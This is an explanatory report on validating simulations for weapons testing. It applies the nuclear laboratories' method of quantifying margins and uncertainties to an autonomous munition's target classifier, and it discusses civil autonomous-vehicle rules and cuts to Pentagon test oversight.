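- Laboratory experiments. These include *subcritical* experiments, which never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The country had conducted 34 of them by May 2024. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Security* also lists the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser, and the Z machine, which produces huge electrical pulses.
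- Surveillance, in which engineers inspect aging weapons and test some parts until they fail.
- Simulation codes that model the explosion. Engineers adjust these codes to match selected past tests.

The Pentagon does not let testers validate a simulation with data that engineers used to fit it. The nuclear laboratories would have trouble meeting this rule because they cannot get data from new explosions. They can check parts of their codes against new laboratory experiments, but these cover only a small range of the conditions in a nuclear explosion.

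Every year the directors of the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories write to the secretary of energy to say whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume testing to keep it so. They began using QMU to help with this assessment in 2001, according to the opening chapter of the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009). Before then, many outsiders saw the laboratories' research as unfocused and could not tell which experiments mattered for which warhead.

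### The method, step by step

Suppose a motor must deliver at least 100 units of power to open a heavy door.

1. Engineers list every quantity that has to stay within a limit for the system to work. Each is a *performance gate*. For the door, the gates might include the motor's power, the battery's voltage and the strength of the hinges.
2. For each gate they find the *margin*, M, which is the distance between the expected value and the limit. They expect the motor to deliver 130 units, so M = 130 − 100 = 30.
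3. They estimate the total *uncertainty*, U. The motor might deliver 7 units less than expected, and the door might need 3 units more, so U = 7 + 3 = 10.
4. They divide one by the other. Here M/U = 30/10 = 3. A ratio well above 1 is grounds for confidence, and a ratio near or below 1 means that the gate needs attention.

The method works best where performance has a "cliff". Eardley and colleagues give the example of the spark in a gasoline engine. A spark below a threshold energy does not ignite the fuel, but with any spark above it, the fuel releases almost the same amount of energy. Engineers therefore don't need to know the spark's energy precisely, as long as they know it is far above the threshold.

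An imperfect simulation can therefore be good enough. If it overstates the motor's power by 15 units, the door still opens. The systematic uncertainty that ruins an estimate of a rare failure rate does little harm here, as long as it is smaller than the margin and engineers have good reason to believe it is.

Engineers can also track the ratio over time. If the motor loses two units of power a year, M/U falls from 3 to 2 in five years, and they can replace the motor before the ratio falls much further. The laboratories can use the same calculation to decide when to replace a warhead's gas bottle.

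Raising the margin does not always raise its ratio to the uncertainty, U. Suppose engineers install a new motor that should deliver 150 units, but they have tested it so little that U rises from 10 to 25. The margin grows from 30 to 50, but the ratio falls from 3 to 2. For this reason, Eardley and colleagues warned the laboratories against studying margins and uncertainties separately.

### What two reviews found

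Eardley and colleagues called the method "highly promising" but unfinished. For most of the possible failures that the laboratories had studied, the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) was between 2 and 10. At least one component had an unsatisfactory ratio, and the laboratories planned a design change that would raise it a great deal while making another part slightly worse. The laboratories had used the method to direct money to a real weakness, which is good evidence that it helps managers set priorities. This is weaker evidence that the warheads work, because the laboratories could not have assessed a failure that nobody had thought of.

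The National Research Council's committee reached a similar conclusion four years later. It called QMU a "sound and valuable framework" and urged the laboratories to use it more, but added that QMU alone was not enough to certify a warhead and that experienced designers still had to judge the evidence.

Both groups were more critical of how the laboratories estimated uncertainty (U). According to the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the laboratories put much of their effort into varying the inputs to their codes and seeing how much the results changed. This method assumes the code is otherwise correct. The codes left out some physics and treated other parts crudely, and the computers of the time could not solve the best equations accurately enough. Engineers compensated for the largest gaps with four adjustable settings, or "knobs", which they tuned to match past tests. A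 senior manager at Sandia told the committee that measuring uncertainty was still "a goal at this point, not a reality".

The laboratories had not even agreed on what U meant. Some calculations treated it as one standard deviation and others as two. There are also several ways to combine the parts of U and to define M, and they give different answers for the same motor:

| Convention | M | U | M/U |
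|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two uncertainties | 30 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Combine them as independent chance errors, √(7² + 3²) | 30 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| Subtract U from the margin first, as Eardley and colleagues did | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |

A commander who heard only that one motor scored 2 and another 3.9 would choose the second, although they are the same motor.

The link between M/U and a probability is even looser. It depends on the shape of the distribution, which engineers often do not know. All four rows below have M/U = 3, with U = 10:

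| What the uncertainty of 10 means | Chance that the motor is too weak |
|---|---|
| An absolute limit on the error | Zero |
| Two standard deviations of a bell curve | One in a billion |
| One standard deviation of a bell curve | One in 740 |
| Half of all errors are smaller than 10, with very long tails (a Lorentzian curve) | One in 10 |

For a one in 10,000 chance of failure, the motor would need a ratio of 3.7 under the third assumption and more than 3,000 under the last. Eardley and colleagues did not think past tests could determine the shape of the distribution for nuclear components, because the archive covered too many designs with too few tests of each. They did not expect it to become large enough for confident statistics even if testing resumed.

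They also wanted to measure how often the experts were wrong. From informal conversations, they estimated that about 24 of nearly 1,200 American tests, or 2%, had surprised their planners. That probably overstates the risk for today's warheads, since some tests deliberately explored unfamiliar designs. The reviewers considered 2% acceptable because the uncertainty in the systems that command and deliver the weapons is greater. For the commander's munition, a 2% chance of error would be 200 times the limit of one wrong attack in 10,000.

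The nuclear laboratories mainly want to know whether a warhead will work when used, and a small chance of a dud does not defeat that purpose. The munition's testers, however, have to show that a harmful error almost never happens. The laboratories also have to prevent accidental explosions, which is closer to the commander's problem, but both reviews concentrated on performance.

### The dispute over resuming nuclear tests

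In October 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that some listeners thought he meant missile tests rather than nuclear explosions. In December, the Congressional Research Service still could not say what policy would change, if any.

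Officials responsible for the weapons still express confidence in them. Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to head American nuclear forces, told senators that existing work was enough to establish the warheads' reliability (Navy Times, *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*, 2026). In May 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright testified that the laboratories' leaders had again certified the stockpile as reliable without explosive tests. He agreed that reliability did not require explosive testing but said the president might have "other reasons" for a test (Senator Jacky Rosen's office, *Rosen Pushes Energy Secretary to Admit Explosive Nuclear Testing is Not Needed*, 2026). The laboratory directors have reported every year for decades that the stockpile is reliable without such tests, according to Senator Hirono's office (*Hirono, Colleagues Demand Trump Administration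 Reverse Course on Nuclear Weapons Testing*).

Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued in 2024 that the United States must test new nuclear weapons "in the real world" and not only with computer models, according to Arms Control Today's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*. His argument is strongest for new designs, which may differ from anything in the archive of past tests, and weaker for the existing stockpile. By the zero-failure rule, one successful explosion would rule out only failure rates above 95%. Engineers would learn more from an instrumented test because they could use its measurements to correct their codes, but a handful of tests would still leave most of the uncertainty.

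Much of the dispute is about strategy rather than reliability. Some supporters of a test have wanted it as leverage in arms control talks. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued that renewed testing would help Russia and China most, because the United States has run more tests and has better computers. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports that other experts made the same point.

No American nuclear explosion appears to have followed by early October 2026. On September 30, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada. According to NNSA (2026), the aim was to better detect small nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked the experiment to allegations that China tests in secret. A week later,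 Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the administration was seeking to exchange nuclear site visits with China. The delay does not show whether the president will order a test, since the government allows 24 to 36 months to prepare for one.

### Five conditions, applied to a munition

The case for QMU in nuclear weapons rests on five conditions, and warheads themselves meet some of them only partly.

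| Condition | Nuclear warhead | Munition's motor | Munition's target recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Mostly, with four knobs covering gaps | Yes | Only up to the point where light reaches the sensor |
| Continuous margins | Yes, for many steps in the explosion | Yes | A score exists but may jump |
| Fixed design | Nearly, although replacement parts add small changes | Usually | No, if engineers retrain the network |
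| Large test archive | Over 1,000 tests, few near the limits | Yes, since bench tests are cheap | Possibly, but not from the next war |
| No opponent inside the process | Yes, once the explosion starts | Mostly | No |

Known physics lets engineers extend a result from conditions they have tested to ones they have not. In a warhead, the first stage must release enough energy to set off the second, and the conservation of energy limits how wrong a calculation can be. Physics also predicts how much infrared light a bus gives off, but no physical law predicts which label a neural network will attach to the resulting image.

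Old test evidence stays relevant when a weapon's design stays the same. NNSA worried that many small repairs would gradually make warheads differ from the ones engineers had tested. In 2007 it chose a Livermore design for a replacement warhead with larger margins, but Congress refused to fund the program for 2008. A munition's software can change much faster than a warhead. Engineers can name the few gates affected by replacing a gas bottle, but retraining a network can change its response to every image.

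Testers can collect more data on a munition than on a nuclear weapon. They may legally test the real seeker as often as they like, and at 100 captive passes a day they would need 11 days to exceed the number of nuclear tests the United States has conducted. The data are harder to rely on, though, because the vehicles on a wartime road may look unlike any the testers recorded, whereas the physics of plutonium stays the same.

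The opponent is the biggest obstacle to transferring the method to autonomous weapons. A nuclear explosion ends before an enemy could interfere with it, so engineers can treat the remaining variation as accidental. An enemy adapting to a munition will look for the gate with the smallest margin and exploit it. If the seeker has plenty of margin against dust but very little against painted panels, trials in dust will show almost nothing about how it will perform once the enemy starts using painted panels.

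### Identical copies of the software

The National Research Council's committee used two hypothetical cases to show that the same 10% failure probability can have very different meanings. In the first, loose manufacturing makes 10% of devices fail. In the second, the devices are practically identical, and there is a 10% chance that they all fail because engineers have misunderstood a material. Using two devices raises the chance that at least one works from 90% to 99% in the first case but leaves it at 90% in the second.

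Suppose analysts put the chance of a wrong attack at 1%, and an army expects 1,000 engagements near buses. If the errors are independent, the army should expect about ten wrong attacks. If the 1% is instead the chance of a flaw that makes every copy attack wrongly, the army will probably see none, but it has a 1% chance of seeing 1,000. The average is ten in both cases, but a commander might reasonably accept one risk and refuse the other. Munitions that run the same software are closer to the second case.

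A single live shot would reveal a flaw that appeared in every engagement, but testers could easily miss a flaw that appeared only in dust, even if every copy had it.

The committee suggested reporting a probability for each possible failure rate. For example, testers might report a 90% chance that the munition's failure rate is one in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The average, about one in 900, matches neither rate, and reporting it alone would hide that one more experiment in dust might settle which is correct.

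### Trying the method on a target classifier

Suppose the munition's classifier gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles a truck, and the munition attacks anything above 0.9. On captive passes, buses typically score 0.01. The testers think variation in the image could raise this by 0.09, to 0.10. The margin M is 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89 and the uncertainty U is 0.09, so M/U is about 9.9, which looks excellent.

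That number depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Classifiers commonly calculate the log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), and then convert it into the score s. On the log-odds scale, the typical bus is at −4.6, a high-scoring bus at −2.2 and the attack threshold at +2.2. The margin is 6.8 and the uncertainty is 2.4, so M/U is only 2.8 for the same network and the same buses. Engineers can restate any quantity on another scale, but using logarithms would move the motor's ratio only from 3 to 3.1. They can also measure real motors to learn which scale best describes the variation.

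Buses also vary much more than warheads of one type do. A bus half hidden behind a tree might score 0.85, which leaves a margin of 0.05 and a ratio of about 0.6. Because each scene has its own margin, testers would need to know how many wartime scenes have a small margin or none to get a failure rate, which is what they set out to learn.

The classifier may also fail abruptly under conditions that nobody has tested. Engineers can find the voltage at which a detonator stops working by turning the voltage down, but an image has thousands of pixels, and a strip of tape might raise a bus's score from 0.01 to 0.95 even if none of the conditions that the testers varied has changed. For a particular image, engineers can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size per pixel will alter the label. That margin usually covers only slight changes, while dust or a tree can completely change a large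 part of the image.

Testers can define sound margins for many of the things that the classifier depends on:

| Quantity | Limit | Expected | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels across the vehicle when the munition decides | At least 20 | 35 | 5 | 3 |
| Time left for an operator to abort | At least 3 seconds | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | 3 |
| Temperature of the onboard computer | At most 85°C | 65°C | 5°C | 4 |

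The munition can measure some of these quantities in flight and abort the attack if one is outside its limit. This would prevent attacks based on blurred images or a failing computer. The munition could still mistake a bus for a truck in a sharp image, so testers would need other evidence for the failure rate.

### What weapons testers can borrow

The most useful thing to copy is the uncertainty budget, a list of every known source of error with a size beside each one. Suppose the seeker simulation's error in the rate of confusing buses with trucks could come from four sources:

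| Source of error | Possible size (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Missing or unrealistic dust | 0.8 |
| Too few models of buses | 0.6 |
| Wrong mix of roads and traffic | 0.4 |
| Sensor noise | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 |

A team that spent a year perfecting the simulated sensor noise would only reduce the total to 1.8 points. Officials can see from the budget that the next live trials should focus on dust and unfamiliar buses, and that the simulation is nowhere near accurate enough to support a limit of 0.01%. The sizes will often be rough guesses, and the budget may omit an item, but reviewers can challenge a written guess more easily than an unstated one.

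Rival teams can do much of that reviewing. Los Alamos and Livermore both design nuclear warheads, and Eardley and colleagues wanted the government to keep enough duplicate expertise for full peer review, even of work that seemed unimportant at the time. A weapons program could pay a second team to build its own seeker simulation from its own recordings. Both teams would submit predictions before each live trial, and testers would look closely wherever the predictions differed. Companies that guard their software might resist, so the contract would have to require access. Agreement between the teams would still be limited evidence, since both could overlook the same thing.

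Those sealed predictions would also record how often the experts are wrong, like the 2% estimate for nuclear tests. Eardley and colleagues asked the laboratories to put past test failures into a searchable database and use it to train new designers. Weapons testers could do this cheaply across many programs, so a team working on one seeker would learn which omissions had led the last team into error.

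The laboratory directors' yearly letters are also worth copying. A senior tester could be required to state in writing whether the existing evidence is enough or the munition needs more live trials. The directors have a reason to defend their own program, and a weapons tester might face similar pressure, but a signed answer at least makes someone responsible for it.

Copying the whole nuclear program would cost far too much for most weapons. NNSA requested $4.2 billion in fiscal year 2026 for the research and engineering account that includes much of this work. A maker of cheap drones cannot afford two rival laboratories, but several drone programs could share one set of recordings, one failure database and one independent review team.

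## Limits on simulated evidence, and re-accreditation after changes

Engineers may update a munition's software every few weeks, but an accreditation covers only one version of the weapon, one version of the simulation, and one intended use. If any of these changes, the accreditation may no longer apply to the munition that troops are using, even if no official has withdrawn it.

### What to rerun after a change

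| Change | Evidence in doubt | What testers need to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Software update outside target recognition, such as new steering code | Simulated flights with the old code | Simulated flights with the new code, and a few live ones |
| Retrained recognition network | Every estimate of how often the seeker confuses buses with trucks | Fresh passes over real vehicles, paired runs, failure searches and the runs for record on target recognition |
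| New enemy vehicles, jammers or tactics | The threat model and the assumed mix of conditions | Measurements of the new equipment, then every run that it affects |
| Use in new conditions, such as rain | None for dry weather, but no evidence exists for rain | Live trials in rain, then a separate accreditation decision |
| Update to the simulator itself | The match between live and simulated results | The comparison with live data that engineers did not use for the update |

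Retraining the network requires the most checking. A steering update requires much less, but it may still affect recognition. If the munition now approaches from a steeper angle, for example, the seeker's images will show more bus roofs and fewer windows.

A program office knows when it releases software, but it may not learn of a new enemy disguise until the munition has attacked several buses. Someone outside the program, such as an intelligence officer who follows the enemy's tactics, should therefore be able to order a review.

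### An update every four weeks

Suppose the Army releases a new version of the seeker software every four weeks. DOT&E must receive a validation plan at least 30 days ahead, so if the Army submitted each version's plan on release day, the next version would come out two days before the notice period ended.

The testers can fly enough captive passes. At 200 per version, they need 2,600 a year, which takes 26 days at 100 passes a day. Live shots are a much tighter constraint. Thirty a year allow about two per version, and two shots without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 78%.

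Repeated testing also produces more wrong decisions. The 200-pass test described earlier has about a 5% risk of rejecting an accurate simulation, which gives a 49% chance of at least one false alarm over 13 versions. The test has about a 79% chance of catching a three-point error, so if three of the year's updates each cause such an error, the testers have only about an even chance of catching all three.

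Testers can reduce the work by running the old and new software on the same recorded scenes. If d is the share of engagements in which the two versions decide differently, then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d

If the versions agree on all of 30,000 independent scenes, d is below one in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Thirty clean shots with the old version would then still count almost fully, and the bound for the new version would rise from 9.5% to 9.51%. (Confidence in the sum of these two 95% bounds is 90%.)

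A retrained network will probably disagree with the old one more often. Suppose the versions differ on 600 of the 30,000 scenes. Reviewers only have to examine those 600, and might find 12 buses that only the new version would attack and 20 that only the old one would. The new version's error rate would then be about 0.03 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 0.02 points. Engineers should still study the 12 new errors, since they may share a cause that is more common in war than in the scenes.

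This comparison needs no flights, and a computer can do most of it overnight. But recorded scenes don't change with the munition's movements, so if the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the recording doesn't show what it would have seen next. The scenes also contain only the disguises in use when they were recorded, and developers who see the results every month will gradually fit the software to them. Testers need to add new recordings regularly and keep some of them secret from the developers.

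### What civil regulators require of simulation

Regulators of self-driving cars must also decide how far to trust simulation for software that keeps changing. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union. Manufacturers may support an application with simulation, test-track maneuvers and drives in real traffic, but approval tests may not be "based solely on computer simulations". American law sets a similar limit for major weapons. The European regulation goes further by listing the minimum tests that the approving authority must conduct or witness, such as one where a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at five kilometers an hour. The authority also chooses the combinations of speed, distance and road shape, so a manufacturer cannot select only the easy ones.

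Simulated results count only after an assessment of the simulation's credibility. The European Commission requires manufacturers to do the following, among other things:

- They document the data they used to validate the simulation and how they adjusted it to fit real measurements.
- They identify the inputs that affect the results most, and the sources of uncertainty.
- They store every version of the simulation that produced approval data, and trace each result to its version.
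- They make sure that they can repeat any random run exactly.

The assessment ends by defining the envelope in which the simulation may support an approval. This resembles the American practice of accrediting a simulation for an intended use. The record of versions would also be useful for a munition, because testers could see which results came from a version of the simulator that engineers later corrected.

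The regulation lets the manufacturer decide how large a gap between simulation and reality is acceptable, but the manufacturer must justify that gap for each test objective. It also requires validation scenarios good enough that the simulation will "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". No set of tests can guarantee this, for the same reasons as in the dusty-bus example. The European Commission amended the annex containing these rules in March 2026, so manufacturers need to check the 2022 wording against the amended text.

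The United Nations has since written rules for a wider group of countries. Its forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies it as UN Regulation 185. A companion global technical regulation took roughly ten years to draft. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft set no single performance threshold. Manufacturers instead submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

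The UN rules require simulations to meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). An amendment to the companion text, proposed in June 2026, would require manufacturers to document each simulation's scope and limitations (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Officials who use virtual tests to confirm a safety case are expected to stay within that scope, according to a proposed explanation of the UN regulation that GlobalAutoRegs summarizes.

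Manufacturers must also keep monitoring their vehicles after sale. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes duties to report critical and significant occurrences to regulators and to equip vehicles to record safety data.

### The advantage of public roads

Civil regulators' main advantage over weapons testers is continuous data from public roads. Suppose 1,000 automated cars each drive 200 miles a day, and their software makes a certain dangerous error once in 100,000 miles. The fleet will make about 14 such errors a week. If an update doubles the rate, the fleet will make about 28 the next week. At the old rate, a count that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand weeks. The company can then withdraw the update and correct the simulation that failed to predict the problem.

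If an army fires thirty munitions a year, an error that happens once in 100 engagements would appear about once every three years. The army could collect more data by flying the seeker over ordinary roads in peacetime, after every update if necessary, and recording which vehicles the software would have attacked. These flights would show how well the seeker recognizes buses at home, but the army would still lack recordings of roads in the war zone and of an enemy trying to fool the seeker. This second gap matters less for automated cars, because other drivers rarely try to make them crash.

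The civil rules are a good model for managing versions and defining scope, but they allow more trust in simulation than is justified for a weapon. A regulator who accepts a slightly wrong simulation can expect road data to expose the error within weeks or months, while the munition's testers might not discover such an error until the weapon is used in a war.

### The dispute over speed and simulation

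In a November 2025 speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "speed to delivery is now our organizing principle", according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He said the Pentagon meant to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in operations. Using more simulation is an obvious way to shorten testing, though he was not speaking about simulation in particular.

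The best argument for speed is that troops who wait for a better weapon are also in danger. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that 79 major weapons programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years in 2019. Programs often attributed delays to problems found in testing. If the munition would replace artillery that kills more civilians, a long search for its rarest errors could lead to more deaths. But that argument depends on a fair estimate of the munition's error rate, which a simulation that nobody has checked since the last update cannot provide.

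DOT&E also supports wider use of simulation, but in March 2026 it said simulation "must be rigorously and continuously verified, validated, and accredited". It plans to use data from contractors' tests and from troops operating early versions, and wants companies to build diagnostics into their software. This approach suits frequent updates much better than a single decision before fielding does. DOT&E has not yet set a schedule for continuous verification, validation and accreditation, and its manuals still describe a process that ends with one accreditation.

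*The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* similarly points out that traditional ranges and certification checklists do not suit drone swarms and constantly changing software. It proposes letting validated results from developmental testing count toward operational evaluations earlier. That would save live-fire shots, provided the software has not changed too much between the two.

Critics in Congress focus on who checks the evidence. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that cuts to DOT&E put troops and taxpayers' money at risk. They noted that Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. Their best argument is that officials under pressure to deliver a weapon should not be the only ones who judge the evidence for it. This argument is especially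 strong for simulation, because a program office can change a simulator's assumptions far more easily than the result of a live shot.

The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that money wasted on faulty weapons will eventually far exceed any savings from the cuts. This is plausible because repairing hundreds of weapons costs much more than testing a few, but nobody can calculate the cost of undiscovered faults in advance.

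### How many people are left to check

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30, and ended its contractor support. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) noted that 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time. GAO examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), and its figures show that the office has since regained some posts:

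| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| All authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The rows for May 2025 add up to only 89 because GAO did not break down the other 37 posts. The recovery has been mostly in space and cyber. The land warfare staff, who would presumably handle the Army's munition, have about a quarter of their earlier posts.

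About 90 programs also left DOT&E's oversight list, which shrank from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. The shorter list did not make up for the lost staff. The office had about two programs for each authorized civilian post before the cuts, almost six just after them and nearly four in January 2026. The ratio is rough because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military officers and contractors.

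The staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought weapons had become more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times noted gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which matters for any simulation that includes jamming. The loss of contractor support disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO found a greater risk but did not identify a fielded weapon with a fault that DOT&E had missed because of the cuts.

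Hegseth argued that the cuts would save $300 million a year and remove "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Software could also take over some of the routine work, such as comparing two versions of a seeker on recorded scenes. But Warren and Norcross wrote that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the reorganization, and they asked who had calculated the savings.

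Congress has pushed back but has not restored the posts. Its fiscal year 2026 defense act requires the secretary to request enough money for the director's legal duties. House and Senate negotiators also proposed $336 million for the Pentagon's test activities, about $18 million more than the White House requested, according to ArcaMax.

Many new weapons may escape this oversight. The Pentagon's "middle tier" of acquisition is a faster route for prototyping and fielding, and only 15 of its roughly 110 efforts were on DOT&E's list in February 2026. DOT&E staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require some form of DOT&E oversight for these programs.

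The public can also check less than before. By July 31, 2026, DOT&E had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website. A defense official said adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable because AI is good at combining scattered facts. But adversaries have probably kept copies of the years of reports already published, while independent researchers lose access to future findings about faulty simulations.

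### Limits that could work

A smaller office cannot examine every update in depth, so accreditations need limits that hold between reviews. The simplest is to restrict the munition to the conditions that testers have validated. For example, its software could block attacks at night, in rain or from more than three kilometers away. A software limit is more reliable than one in a manual, which a tired operator may forget. But an enemy who notices that the munition doesn't attack at night will move trucks then. Commanders may then demand a wider limit, which testers should treat as a request for new validation.

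An army can also release the munition in stages. The European Union took a similar approach with automated vehicles, starting with approvals for small series, which the European Commission called a "progressive but quick" introduction. An operator might have to approve every attack at first. If reviewers find no buses among the first 300 targets the munition proposes, they can estimate that fewer than about 1% of its proposals would be wrong in those conditions. People other than the operator should review the recordings, since operators can make the same mistakes as the seeker.

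Lower error rates take much longer to establish. Supporting a claim of one error in 1,000 proposals takes about 3,000 proposals without an error. Ukraine fired about 330 Excalibur shells a month. At that rate, reaching 3,000 would take nine months, roughly as long as those shells took to lose most of their accuracy.

Monitoring after fielding needs a rule that the army sets in advance. Suppose the simulation predicts one wrong attack in 10,000 engagements, and troops fire 500 munitions. If the prediction is right, the chance of two or more wrong attacks is about one in 800, so the army could agree to suspend autonomous attacks after the second. If the real rate is one in 100, this rule has a 96% chance of triggering a suspension within 500 engagements. But if investigators confirm only one wrong attack in five, the chance falls to 26%.

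Because so many errors may go unseen, the army should also watch for signs that conditions have changed, such as a rise in vehicles that the classifier rates as ambiguous. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed expanding a demonstration of near real-time monitoring to at least three more weapon platforms. Jamming could still hide many of the most informative engagements.

Finally, each accreditation could carry an expiry date. The European rules already put one on the certificate for a manufacturer's safety management system, though not on its simulations. The date should differ between parts of a simulation. A model of the munition's flight might stay valid for years if the airframe doesn't change, but evidence about the seeker should expire with each retraining unless a comparison of versions supports keeping it. In wartime, the threat model may need a review every month.

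When a munition's accreditation expires, it would be better to return the munition to operator approval than to ground it, and to restore its autonomy once testers have completed the overdue checks. Grounding every munition in the middle of a battle would soon lead to routine waivers. A commander who cannot wait for the checks could ask for an extension, but a named official should have to sign it and state which checks are missing.
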